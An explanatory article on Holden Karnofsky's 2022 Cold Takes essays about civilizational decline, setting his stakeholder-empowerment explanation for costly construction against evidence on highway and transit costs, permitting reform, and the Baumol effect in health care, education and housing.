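# Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essays on civilizational decline

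## The announced essay, the published essays and the claim they examine

In January 2022 Holden Karnofsky published several essays on his blog, Cold Takes, about whether modern societies are losing abilities that earlier societies had, an idea usually called civilizational decline. People who make this claim point to the lack of a living composer with Beethoven's standing, scientific progress that looks slow for the number of scientists, the price of a degree or a hospital stay, and the difficulty rich cities have building subway stations. Karnofsky accepted one such claim, that building and changing things is getting harder, but rejected the broader thesis that society is becoming less competent.

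Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. He then co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile describes as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. He is a member of its technical staff and works mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments for reducing the risks of its AI systems. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and the Carnegie Endowment discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The essays predate the job by three years, but the connection is relevant because, in writing about slowing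 innovation, he names AI as one of the most likely ways to keep innovation going.

### The missing title

The sequence began on 4 January 2022 with *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, in which Karnofsky asked why the most acclaimed artists and scientists come disproportionately from the distant past. He listed four follow-ups: "How artistic ideas could get harder to find", "Why it matters if ideas get harder to find", "'Civilizational decline' stories I buy" and "Cost disease and civilizational decline". A note beside the list marks the last two as not yet published. The fourth came out on 27 January, but the index of Cold Takes has no post with the third title.

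*Empowerment and Stakeholder Management*, published on 18 January, probably took the place of the announced essay. In it Karnofsky discusses the view that things are getting harder and more expensive to build, and writes "I basically buy the idea". The announced title also uses the verb "build". The date fits too, since the second follow-up on the list appeared on 11 January and the fourth on 27 January. The index has only four posts between them: a collection of links, the essay on stakeholders, a note on a book, and a round-up of readers' reactions. Of these, only the essay on stakeholders sets out a story of decline. In its first footnote Karnofsky places it alongside his earlier writing on quality of life and on innovation, and in the essay of 27 January he refers back to it as one of the explanations he had already laid out.

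Some details fit this identification less well. The announced title referred to "stories", but the essay has one main story with a couple of supporting mechanisms. Karnofsky does not mention the old title in the essay, and he did not give it the "next in series" link that joins several neighbouring posts. The identification is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. The note "not yet published" is no evidence that he abandoned the essay, since the same note still covers the essay on cost disease, which he did publish.

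The blog's index gives dates without years. The year comes from two other sources. Chartable, a podcast directory, dates the audio version of the Beethoven essay to 4 January 2022. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*, Karnofsky (2021) opened a space for comments on the stakeholder essay early on 18 January 2022 and confirmed later that day that the essay was up.

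### The collapsing civilizational competence hypothesis

Karnofsky named the general thesis only at the end of the sequence, in Cold Takes' *Cost disease and civilizational decline*, where he called it the collapsing civilizational competence hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people today, despite having enormous wealth, advanced technology and a huge population to draw on, cannot match the past in music, literature, scientific innovation, providing affordable education and health care, or even building subway stations. The conclusion is "Something is badly broken in our culture."

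The complaint is about what a society achieves relative to its resources. Building few subway stations might therefore be evidence for it in a rich society, but not in a poor one. The hypothesis also claims both that performance has worsened in each of these areas and that a single cultural failure is the cause in all of them. Somebody could fully accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

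Karnofsky doubts that the areas belong together. He sorts them into innovation stagnation, meaning a fall in acclaimed or measured innovation relative to the number of people able to innovate, and cost disease, meaning rising costs without matching benefits. Innovation stagnation concerns what he calls the "tiny upper tail of innovators", whereas cost disease concerns the average cost of providing goods and services to everybody. A society could therefore have brilliant physicists and badly run hospitals, or the reverse. He grants that one explanation might cover both, such as everyone getting worse at everything, but thinks this unlikely. His statement of the hypothesis omits housing, which people usually include under cost disease, although he discusses it in the same essay.

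Karnofsky put this statement of the hypothesis together from remarks he had heard in casual conversation, and he had not found a major formal defence of it. He had made a similar complaint about the idea of a lost golden age of innovation, saying that the writers with the most detailed work on stagnation seemed to endorse it mainly in interviews. His examples were the investor Peter Thiel, who blamed over-regulation and the discouraging effect of past failures; the economist Tyler Cowen, who talked about complacency; and Patrick Collison, who suspected ageing institutions. A commenter with the username HowieL replied in Karnofsky's forum thread that Thiel's book *Zero to One* contains something like a golden-age argument in its chapter "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket", but HowieL was recalling the chapter from memory and did not set out its argument.

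The claim has no agreed text, so Karnofsky chose its wording and combined art, science, prices and construction in it. Someone who worried only about construction, for example, might not recognise the position he rejects.

### The reply that the hypothesis cherry-picks

Karnofsky first answers that the hypothesis picks out the bad cases and ignores the good ones. He concedes that the hypothesis would be stronger if things were getting worse everywhere, with quality of life, wealth, technological capability and athletic ability all in decline, but many things have improved. The same objection applies to the list of rising prices. He guesses that if food and energy had become more expensive while schooling and medicine became cheaper, people would complain about cost disease in much the same way.

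Karnofsky also thinks that people lean towards stories of decline whatever the evidence. To illustrate this, he charted well-known rankings of the top 100 baseball players and the top 96 basketball players by the middle year of their careers. The rankings favour earlier players to a degree he finds ridiculous, given how much he believes play in both sports has improved. His evidence of improvement is fairly informal (for basketball he recommends watching videos from different eras), so the charts illustrate the bias more than they measure it.

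Most of the evidence for general improvement comes from a series Karnofsky published in October and November 2021. In the opening post, *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he complained that the usual case for progress begins too late. He went through the 73 figures in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues for improvement, leaving out one taken from a web comic, and found that only six began before 1700. He wanted to know whether life tends to get better as people accumulate knowledge and abilities, or whether the last few centuries are unusual.

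For the industrial era, Karnofsky's answer is close to Pinker's. In the second post, *Has life gotten better?*, he listed sixteen things that affect quality of life, from hunger and violence to friendship and job satisfaction, and looked for data collected by one consistent rule over time. He avoided diaries and historians' descriptions because they leave too much room for the reader's outlook. Extreme poverty has fallen worldwide since 1820 and child mortality since 1800, while literacy has risen since 1800 and life expectancy since 1870. Working hours have fallen in richer countries since 1870.

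The same table shows exceptions. Obesity has risen since 1975, and deaths from substance use disorders have risen since 1990. Mental health looks mostly flat where data exist. Karnofsky found no good long-run data on job satisfaction or a sense of meaning. He guesses that job satisfaction has improved, largely because people now have more choice. His conclusion covers only humans. He calls factory farming a "massive negative development" for animals, serious enough to complicate any claim that life in general has improved.

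How life changed before industrialisation is much less clear. Karnofsky thinks it probably got worse when agriculture began, though he isn't confident, and he finds the long period between early farming and the Industrial Revolution "very unclear". Violence shows no obvious trend over recent centuries once he counts large-scale atrocities along with everyday killing, although many people assume it has declined steadily.

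His summary chart of all human history should be read with care for the same reason. He based it mostly on income per person, on a logarithmic scale, but raised the figures for the period before agriculture. He assumed that 75% of people then lived in nomadic, egalitarian groups and that living this way was worth as much as a fourfold income. He describes the adjustment as somewhat arbitrary and says he wanted the result to stay below today's level because that was already his view. The chart therefore reflects his beliefs about early history and adds no evidence for them. He concludes from the series that "life has gotten better" is mostly a fact about a few hundred years, and that people should not treat it as a law that will hold as technology advances.

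### What the reply can and cannot refute

These gains refute a claim of universal decline. They also weaken the inference from a few failures to a broken culture. If a society carries out a hundred largely unrelated kinds of activity, some will probably get worse over any fifty years. A person looking for decline can list those and leave out the rest, but the list would give no reason to think the failures share a cause.

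But each item in the collection could still be true. If a city can no longer build subway stations as cheaply as it once did, a fall in child mortality does not restore that ability. Two of Karnofsky's counterexamples, wealth and technological capability, are already part of the hypothesis, which is that so much wealth and technology produce so little. Evidence that both are still growing strengthens it, if anything.

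Quality of life is also an indirect measure of competence. People may live longer because old discoveries reach more of them, and this could continue for decades after the rate of new discovery had fallen. Many of the encouraging trends also cover one or two centuries, while the rise in costs that worries people happened over the past several decades, so a trend that has risen strongly since 1820 could still include poor recent decades.

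The economist Angus Deaton has since raised that possibility about well-being. In *The Great Escape* (2013), he wrote that life was better than at any time in history. Deaton (2023) thought this was probably no longer true, even for the typical person, and left open whether the reversal would be temporary. His doubt is about how well people live, so it is not direct evidence of lost skill, but it weakens a reply that depends on life being at its best now, which was Karnofsky's view when he wrote the series.

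Douglas Knight, a reader, made a more direct challenge in Karnofsky's forum thread in March 2022, commenting that "Knowledge is not a ratchet." He said that scholars in Alexandria lost scientific knowledge century after century for about five hundred years from 150 AD, probably without noticing. He proposed a test that doesn't depend on critics' tastes, which is to find discoveries that people made twice and compare how long each age took. If the later age took longer, that would be strong evidence that the earlier age was better at the work, but a faster later age would prove little, since it may have had the earlier age's work to draw on. Knight gave no sources for his history, and his further claim that the Hellenistic period covered virtually all scientific progress until at least 1600 is a very large one. But a single well-documented case of lost knowledge would be enough to show that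 particular abilities can disappear, and no list of improvements elsewhere could rule out another case today.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky finds no good case that society is becoming less competent "across the board" or forgetting how to do basic things, though he allows that it sometimes gets in its own way. He reaches that verdict by examining the examples one at a time, and the cherry-picking argument alone would not have been enough. A more expensive subway station might mean that engineers have lost skills, that wages have risen, or that more people can now object to the work. The shortage of new Beethovens might not be a failure of artists. By 25 January, Karnofsky had decided that he had given too little weight to critics' bias towards the past, as he wrote in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven?"*.

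Activities examined separately may still have a common cause. If those that have become slow or expensive shared a feature that the improving ones lacked, there would be a reason to group them, and the charge of cherry-picking would be much weaker. Karnofsky suggests that for some of them, the cause may be the number of people who care about a decision and can hold it up.

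## Why building and changing things gets harder

Karnofsky attributes the difficulty of building to empowerment, a change he welcomes. He uses the term for the long-run growth in people's options and capabilities, including wealth, education and technology, and considers it one of the most robust trends in history. Empowered people are more demanding stakeholders, his word for anyone who cares about a decision, wants a say in it and might react badly to the result. Stakeholder management means satisfying these people, or at least keeping them from blocking the decision.

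Karnofsky argues that as people become richer, better educated and better informed, more of them form views on a proposed subway station or housing block and act on those views. The builder has to consult them, change the plans to suit them, or wait while they appeal, all of which takes time and money. Because the objectors want different things, a concession to one may upset another. With enough active objectors, changing anything becomes prohibitively hard. A system in which so many parties can block a decision that little gets done is called a vetocracy.

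Karnofsky expects building and changing things to get harder in companies, legislatures, schools and diplomacy as well as in construction. The problem hardly affects personal decisions, such as where to work or whom to date, because few other people can hold them up.

His most vivid example comes from San Francisco during the pandemic, where two residents appealed against nearly every emergency measure the city's transport agency took over six months. According to the newspaper article he quotes, each of their five appeals would take about 100 hours of staff time, and each hearing would cost $10,000 in officials' and lawyers' time. The agency's director, Jeffrey Tumlin, said an appeal took more time and money than creating the programme it challenged. The total of about 500 hours and $50,000 is small for a large city, but two people could more than double the cost of setting up a measure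 without persuading anyone else to join them.

Two other processes can make change harder even if the number of stakeholders stays the same. One is the growth of legacy systems, which nobody would design today but which many people have built their routines or businesses around. Government offices still use paper forms and fax machines, and replacing them is a huge project, although it would have been easy to use electronic records from the start. The designers of HTML, the language of web pages, once had great freedom, but a basic change now could break many websites. This is an obstacle even if no website owner complains, so legacy systems can slow change without any growth in empowerment.

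The other process is kludgeocracy, Steven Teles's term for government by accumulated patches. A new policy has to fit around existing systems and include compromises with its opponents, which makes the overall system harder to understand. That makes the effects of the next change harder to predict, and that change needs patches of its own.

### Stakeholders or red tape

Karnofsky prefers this explanation to complaints about "red tape" because he thinks the rules are mostly a symptom. Institutions add forms and reviews because private individuals complain or sue. He therefore doubts that shrinking government would solve much or lead to more subway stations.

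Environmental review in the United States partly supports Karnofsky's argument. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of many projects that they fund or approve. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, reported that a full impact statement takes about four years on average, and that its typical length has grown from around 400 pages in the late 1970s to around 1,700. The paperwork costs little, and the larger expense comes from the fear of lawsuits, which take a median of 18 months even when the project's opponents lose on every point. Builders choose more expensive routes or add features to avoid being sued. Many agencies also analyse alternatives at greater length than the law requires, to reduce the risk of losing in court.

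But the opponents' power to sue came from legislation and court rulings. Congress passed NEPA, and in 1971 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge agencies' decisions. German courts, by contrast, set aside a permit only if the assessment contained an obvious error that influenced its outcome, according to Liscow. An equally rich and educated objector has less leverage under that rule. Karnofsky acknowledges that how bad the problem is depends on what people can sue over or formally block. Still, the difference in rules limits how much empowerment can explain by itself, since the same growth in wealth and education could lead to very different costs under different rules.

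Karnofsky considers empowerment "worth it" despite the delays, though he sees room for debate. He guesses that most decisions are much better when the people affected contribute. Liscow notes that after NEPA passed, new inner-city highways were less likely to follow existing plans, many of which were damaging, although the law may not have been the reason. Liscow also found that mainly rich areas got more expensive highways in those years. A society could keep its wealth and schooling while narrowing the grounds for a lawsuit, so the value of empowerment does not justify every veto that has come with it.

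### The price of an Interstate mile

The best evidence for Karnofsky's story comes from a study of American highways, an earlier version of which he quotes in Cold Takes. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2021) digitised each state's spending on new Interstate highways and matched it with the miles opened by 1993. The Interstates are well suited to comparing costs over time because planners had settled most of the routes before large federal funding began in 1956, so the states built a fairly uniform product for decades.

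A mile of highway cost $8.5 million on average between 1958 and 1963, in 2016 dollars, and about three times as much by the mid-1980s. The increase stays nearly the same after allowing for slope, water and population density, so the states do not seem to have simply built the easy miles first. Construction wages and materials prices rose too little to explain the increase. Instead, the states built more into each mile. Noise walls, almost unknown before the early 1970s, became common. The share of miles with elevated sections rose by 28%, and the roads became more winding.

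Brooks and Liscow suggest that highway costs rose partly because of "citizen voice", meaning the laws, court rulings and social movements that gave citizens more direct influence over government from the late 1960s. Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit shows how this influence could raise costs. The state built one leg simply in the 1960s, with little resistance. The other leg, built in the 1980s at triple the cost, threatened to split a predominantly Jewish community, and activists fought it for decades. To settle the dispute, the state hired a rabbi as a consultant, sank the whole leg below ground level, put three 700-foot plazas over it, and added noise walls and footpaths.

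The statistical evidence is less clear than this example. Rising family incomes and home values together account for 53% of the increase. Growth in court cases that mention "land use" accounts for 38% when Brooks and Liscow consider it alone, though elsewhere in the paper they put it at about a quarter. These are correlations, and much else changed in America around 1970. The 53% figure is also calculated from the relationship between income and cost before 1970, but Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that a separate test found no significant relationship in those years.

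They call their evidence for citizen voice suggestive, which seems right. The tripling is well established, and its timing fits Karnofsky's story, but it is uncertain how much of it objectors caused. Richer people may have wanted quieter, less intrusive roads, and the federal government was paying 90% of the bill.

The Detroit settlement also illustrates an objection to Karnofsky's doubts about smaller government. Larks, a commenter in his forum thread, pointed out that private firms have always had stakeholders, such as workers and suppliers, and have coped relatively well because they can pay them. Governments create many vetoes whose holders can't be paid to give them up, because that would count as bribery. In Detroit, the state built plazas and walls for its opponents instead, which probably cost more than they were worth to some of them. Larks thought that letting people sell such rights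 would help, and that most people would see this as a libertarian change. Such sales would work best with a few identifiable objectors, because if thousands of people each held a veto, any of them could hold out for a larger payment.

Larks also suggested another link between empowerment and objections, which is that people can now undertake larger projects, and larger projects affect more people.

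### Falling productivity and small builders

The trouble extends beyond roads to construction as a whole. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, after rising through the 1950s and much of the 1960s. Underinvestment does not explain the fall, since capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than in the economy as a whole.

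The figure depends heavily on how statisticians adjust for prices. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the general price index instead of the construction index, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. They therefore also looked at physical output in housing, and found that productivity there had stagnated or fallen over several decades. Their work makes it hard to dismiss the decline as a measurement error, but it does not identify the cause, and objectors are only one possibility.

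*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) proposes land-use regulation as an explanation. Homes built per construction worker barely changed between 1900 and 1940, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply, which shows that productivity in homebuilding can grow. In the paper's model, a large development is less likely than a small one to get permission. Developers therefore propose smaller projects, which keeps building firms small, and small firms have less reason to invest in better methods. If the model is right, local opposition would do harm beyond the delays that Karnofsky describes, because it would also affect what kind of firm survives.

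Their data fit the model. In new single-family housing, 40% of workers are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Housebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. Areas with stricter rules also have smaller and less productive firms, but the difference is modest. Moving from rules like Atlanta's to rules like San Francisco's is associated with a drop of a little over 5% in revenue per employee.

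D'Amico and colleagues calculate that American housebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. The figure is not an estimate of what deregulation would achieve. Productive firms may grow large because they are productive, and places with strict regulation differ from other places in many ways.

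### Countries that build cheaply

Karnofsky believes that new subway stations are getting harder to build in nearly all rich cities. He draws on transit researcher Alon Levy, who traced high costs largely to stations, particularly to tunnelling deep underground to avoid disrupting the street. The cheaper method, called cut-and-cover, is to dig up the street, build the station and put the street back. Karnofsky guesses that cities used it more readily in the past partly because citizens had less power to object.

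Vancouver is a good example. Store owners sued over cut-and-cover work on its Canada Line, and some cases lasted until 2020, 11 years after the line opened. The city is boring its next subway instead, according to the Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities*. The project, based at New York University, has compared more than 900 rail lines in 59 countries.

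New York fits less neatly. The researchers estimate that it could cut its costs by a factor of about ten, and they divide the excess as follows:

| Source of the excess | Effect on total cost |
|---|---|
| Labour | adds 50% |
| Procurement and risk | doubles it |
| Design and management | adds 20–30% |
| Oversized and overdesigned structures, mainly stations | multiplies it by 2.5–3 |

Two stations on New York's Second Avenue Subway are 300 and 400 metres long, though the trains are 186 metres. Stations in France, Sweden and Italy are typically about 5% longer than their trains. Much of the extra space in New York went to staff rooms and machinery, and some went to track crossovers that the city's transit operator wanted. Utilities also held up work, and politicians acted as if the unions could veto staffing changes. All of these groups are stakeholders by Karnofsky's definition, but the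 public's growing wealth and education do not explain their power. New York's costs were already unusually high in the 1930s, long before the rise of citizen voice.

The Transit Costs Project lists the rich countries Sweden, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and South Korea among its low-cost cases, and Swedes and the Swiss are hardly less empowered than Americans. Italy has a formal procedure for every affected public body to state its interests before construction begins. Sweden allows roads, but not pavements, to be closed during building work. American planners often avoid neighbours by running lines along existing railways and highways, yet many foreign tunnels cost about as much as these surface lines, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Eno Releases Major Report on U.S. Transit Costs and Project Delivery*.

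Karnofsky claims that building is getting harder over time, so cheap construction in Sweden does not quite refute him, since a country could build cheaply and still find it harder every decade. But the evidence for a universal trend is thin. Construction productivity fell in only 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson had data from 1996 to 2019. Brooks and Liscow found no upward trend in highway costs abroad, although most of their foreign data came from single recent projects in developing countries. Building did become expensive in London, Hong Kong, Canada and Singapore after 1970. The Transit Costs Project associates this with British habits of privatising work and relying on consultants, but cannot show that these caused the increase.

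That points to a rival explanation, that public agencies have become too weak to manage construction. When Boston first tried to extend its Green Line, the transit agency had four to six full-time employees managing the largest capital project in its history. In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), Liscow, Nober and Slattery examined this problem using road resurfacing, which rarely provokes organised opposition. They surveyed officials and contractors in all 50 states and compared the answers with actual costs. Each additional bidder was associated with costs about 8% lower, and states with more highway staff per resident also paid less.

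These cross-state correlations cannot prove that hiring engineers saves money, so the researchers also compared engineers within California's transport department. They estimated that replacing one of the costliest engineers with a median one would save about $220,000 per project. This suggests that some of America's excess cost is probably unrelated to objectors.

Weak agencies do not easily explain the earlier rise in Interstate costs, because the 20% fall in state highway employment that SSTI's *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs* (2023) describes came later, between 1997 and 2021. The two explanations can reinforce each other, since an understaffed agency is less able to judge which objections deserve a costly concession. Karnofsky's mechanism is convincing for contested projects in places that give objectors strong legal powers. As an account of rich countries in general,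 it leaves out too much of what countries with low building costs do differently.

### Pressure for reform

Karnofsky thought these problems might prove "pretty temporary in the scheme of things", because people would press for new rules as the obstacles became more noticeable. That pressure has grown. In 2023 Congress limited full impact statements to two years and shorter assessments to one, and let applicants ask a court to impose a deadline if an agency missed the limit. In 2025 the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases.

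The Trump administration also wanted to limit NEPA to a smaller group of major actions, as Conversable Economist's *Re-interpreting US Law for Environmental Permitting* (2025) described. In July 2025, a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced the SPEED Act to shorten permitting and narrow NEPA, according to *The Nation’s Permitting System Is Costly and Inefficient* by the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste.

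Faster paperwork may not make building much cheaper. A two-year limit covers the review but not any lawsuit that follows, so a builder who fears being sued will still add the noise walls. Liscow therefore proposes better public participation during planning, and letting a project continue when an omission from its review was unlikely to have changed the decision. People who have learned to use the current rules as leverage would lose some of it, so they have a stake in the reform too. Federal changes also leave in place most local housing rules, which are the ones that matter in D'Amico and colleagues' model.

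In *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (July 2026), Liscow still put American transit costs at about three times those abroad and left open which policies would reduce them most. That comparison came too early to show the effects of the changes made in 2025. New York's East Side Access rail project took 24 years and $11.2 billion to build, according to the Institute for Progress' *Stop Paying More for Less Transit*. At a similar pace, the cost of a line planned under the new rules won't be known for decades.

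## Why education, health care and housing cost more

Most complaints about cost disease concern schools, colleges, hospitals and homes. Economists first used "cost disease" for one theory of rising costs, now usually called the Baumol effect. Karnofsky uses the term more loosely and refers readers to Scott Alexander's *Considerations On Cost Disease* (2017), a blog post that collected many of the figures used in the debate.

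Alexander reported that American schools spent about 2.5 times as much per pupil, after inflation, as they had forty years earlier, while high school students' average reading score went from 285 in 1971 to 287. Health care cost about five times as much as in 1970, and housing about 50% more than fifty years earlier. He asked whether a poor family would rather send a child to a 2016 school, or to a 1975 school and receive $5,000 a year.

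Health spending has risen further since then. It reached $15,474 per person in 2024, or 18.0% of GDP, according to CMS's *NHE Fact Sheet*, which comes from the federal agency that runs Medicare. After inflation, that is seven times the 1970 figure given by DistilINFO. Public schools spent an average of $16,526 per pupil in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Education Data Initiative's *U.S. Public Education Spending Statistics [2026]*. Their income from all sources was higher, at $21,100 per pupil in 2023–24, according to USAFacts' *How are public schools in the US funded?*

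Alexander's largest figure for education, a tenfold increase in the cost of college since 1980, looks too high. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), Helland and Tabarrok found that average tuition, room and board had more than doubled in real terms by 2015. They measured what students paid after discounts, which has risen more slowly than advertised prices.

### Rising incomes and rising bills

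Karnofsky thinks of cost disease as several separate price increases, each of which needs its own explanation. In Cold Takes, he argues that cost disease can't be a general rise in prices because real median household income has grown, or at worst stayed flat. Economists calculate real income by adjusting for the prices of everything households buy, including hospital care, so when it rises, the median household can afford more of the average good.

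The latest data support him. Real median household income reached a record $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). That was about 56% more than in 1967, when it was $56,230 in the same dollars (Contreras, *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*, 2026).

But an average can improve while necessities become harder for some households to buy. Suppose health care triples in price, everything else halves in price, and incomes rise by 30%. A household that used to spend 30% of its income on health care now needs 125% of its old income to buy the same things, so it has a little left over. A household that used to spend half its income on health care needs 175%, so it can no longer afford everything it used to buy.

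Real income gains have also been uneven. Between 2009 and 2024, income rose by nearly 30% for the richest tenth of households, 20% for the median household and nearly 17% for the lowest earners, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Even the lowest earners' incomes therefore rose faster than average prices. In 2025, however, the bottom tenth made no significant gain, and medical expenses put 7.7 million people below the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty line, according to Contreras. Median income had grown only 2.5% since 2019, according to CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025*.

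The items on the list also have more in common than Karnofsky suggests. Helland and Tabarrok found that between 1950 and 2016 the real price of college rose nearly sixfold, and the real prices of health care and legal services more than tripled. Home appliances fell to about a seventh of their earlier price. The price of new cars halved, but the price of car maintenance rose 75%. The items that became more expensive are mostly services that need a lot of labour, which suggests that many of them share a cause.

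### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol argued that services become more expensive because other industries become more productive. In a simple example, 80 factory workers each make 10 units of goods and together pay the wages of 20 teachers, who earn as much as they do. Better machines then double each factory worker's output and wage, while teaching doesn't change. The school has to double its teachers' pay too, or they will leave for the factory.

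| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output per factory worker | 10 | 20 |
| Total factory output | 800 | 1,600 |
| Wage per teacher | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of 20 teachers | 200 | 400 |
| Left for the factory workers | 600 | 1,200 |

Schooling takes a quarter of factory output in both periods. The same schooling now costs twice as many goods, which would look like waste on a chart, but the factory workers also have twice as much left after paying for it.

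This example doesn't explain why health care's share of the American economy has risen, because the share in the example stays the same. For the share to rise, people must also buy more of the service, or its workers' pay must grow faster than other people's. Baumol expected health care's share to keep growing. According to NYU Stern's *A review of Prof. William Baumol’s new book on cost disease* (2012), he argued in his 2012 book that it could reach 62% of national income by 2105 and that this was nothing to worry about.

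People whose pay doesn't keep up would be worse off. In the example, each factory worker's share of the school bill rises from 2.5 units to 5, so a worker whose wage stayed at 10 while everyone else's doubled would have 5 units left instead of 7.5. Alexander had objected that the Baumol effect could not make services less affordable, but he withdrew the objection in Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) after working through a similar case, in which a farmer's pay stands still while concert ticket prices rise. The Economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist covers Why Are the Prices So D*mn High?* (2019), made the same point about doctors, whose pay rises to match what highly qualified people earn elsewhere and has to be covered even by low-paid patients.

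### Do wages explain the increase?

Helland and Tabarrok argue that the Baumol effect explains the rising cost of education and health care better than any other theory they examined. Costs in both rose fastest between 1950 and 1970, when productivity elsewhere was growing fastest. They compared 139 industries from 1987 to 2016 and found that prices rose most where productivity grew least, especially in industries that employed many graduates. Growth in regulation had little connection with price increases.

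The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. An industry that produces less per worker usually has to charge more, whether its work is inherently hard to speed up or its managers are incompetent. The regulation measure is based on the text of federal rules, so it leaves out state licensing of doctors and local planning rules.

They make a better case against administrative bloat as an explanation. Administration stayed at about 16% of spending at public colleges from 1980 to 2014, so it grew no faster than the rest of the budget. They argue that waste can make a service expensive for decades without explaining why its cost keeps rising. To explain the growth in health spending since 1950, administration would now have to make up about 82% of the total.

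In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Alexander found Helland and Tabarrok's case fairly convincing overall, but noted that teachers' salaries were only 6% higher than in 1970, while the cost per pupil had more than doubled. He also countered their argument about shares by pointing out that salaries and benefits together had become a smaller part of school budgets since 1990. Helland and Tabarrok found a 2.6-fold rise in instructional spending per teacher since 1950, but most of that growth came before 1970. The Baumol effect therefore fits the earlier decades much better than the later ones.

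It is less clear how much doctors' pay has risen. Helland and Tabarrok say it has tripled since 1960, while Alexander found sources reporting increases from almost nothing to about 50%. He also pointed out that doctors' pay makes up only about a fifth of health spending.

Some of the extra money pays for more staff. Schools employed 10 staff per 100 pupils in 1980 and 12.5 in 2007, while real spending per pupil doubled. The number of doctors per person has more than doubled since 1960, though patients also get more treatment now. These increases are much smaller than the economist John Cochrane suggested in a comment collected in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cost Disease* (2017), where he argued that these sectors now need ten times as many people for the same output.

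Recent health spending fits the Baumol effect poorly. Health care prices rose more slowly than prices in general from 2021 to 2023, and at the same 2.5% rate in 2024, according to federal actuaries' figures reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Yet total health spending grew by 7.2% in 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that the actuaries attributed this growth mainly to people using more care and more intensive care. These four years are too short a period to refute a theory about decades, and they included a burst of general inflation.

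### Demand, hidden quality and third-party payment

Karnofsky's other main explanation can account for that kind of growth. People become more willing to pay for good education and health care, somebody else pays much of the bill, and they can't easily judge the quality. Alexander writes that even as a doctor choosing insurance for treatment at his own hospital, he picked the middle plan because he had no idea how health insurance worked.

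Rising demand can then increase costs even if the other two conditions never change. Suppose patients pay 10% of any bill, can't tell whether a clinic is good or only looks impressive, and will spend up to $100 of their own money on whichever looks best. A clinic can charge $1,000, but it has to spend much of that on looking impressive or lose patients to a rival. If the patients become richer and will spend $200, the clinic can charge $2,000, even though they still pay 10% and are no worse at judging clinics. Americans paid 11% of health spending out of pocket in 2024, according to CMS, which is close to the 10% in this example.

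The evidence that third-party payment raises costs is mixed. The price of plastic surgery, which patients usually pay for themselves, rose 32% over a period when consumer prices rose 47% and medical costs rose much more, according to an Econlib post. But Alexander noted that veterinary bills, which pet owners mostly pay themselves, have risen at least as fast as human medical bills. At public colleges, students' share of costs rose from about 50% to nearly 75% between 2000 and 2015, yet spending per student kept growing.

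Other critics blamed government more. In another Econlib post, Bryan Caplan accepted Helland and Tabarrok's facts but argued that public spending had greatly amplified the Baumol effect by increasing demand for teachers and doctors. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, Kling suggested that governments raise costs by subsidising demand while restricting supply. He acknowledged that health spending has risen at a similar rate in most developed countries, which makes it harder to blame any one country's policies. But patients pay little directly in most of these countries, so third-party payment could still be a common cause.

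Economists also disagree about how much wealth increases demand. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued that people should spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer, because another year of life is worth more when they can live it comfortably. Helland and Tabarrok cite a study of local oil booms in which health spending grew more slowly than income. This is evidence against Hall and Jones's argument, but a study of regional booms can't capture spending on new treatments that a whole country might develop as it gets richer.

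Karnofsky also guesses that stakeholders raise costs in schools and hospitals, as they do in construction. Alexander described doctors ordering unnecessary $500 psychiatric assessments for fear of lawsuits. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that wide-ranging malpractice reform would reduce health costs by only 0.5%, so lawsuits probably aren't a large part of the explanation. Alexander suspects such estimates miss much of the cost, though, because doctors record these assessments as medically justified.

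### Scarce land

Housing needs land in convenient places, and nobody can produce more of it. Karnofsky considers local opposition to building the most obvious cause of higher housing costs, but he also suggests that land should become more expensive as people get richer. If a hundred families want fifty plots near a city centre and all their incomes double, they can bid twice as much for the same plots. The price would rise even if builders worked as efficiently as ever. Expensive land could also raise the price of anything that needs a central site, including schools and hospitals.

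The rise in land prices resembles the Baumol effect, but higher prices can't create more land the way higher pay can attract more teachers, so the extra money goes to landowners. Homes can still be plentiful where land is scarce, because a tall building can house many families on one plot. The effect on rents therefore depends partly on whether neighbours can block such buildings.

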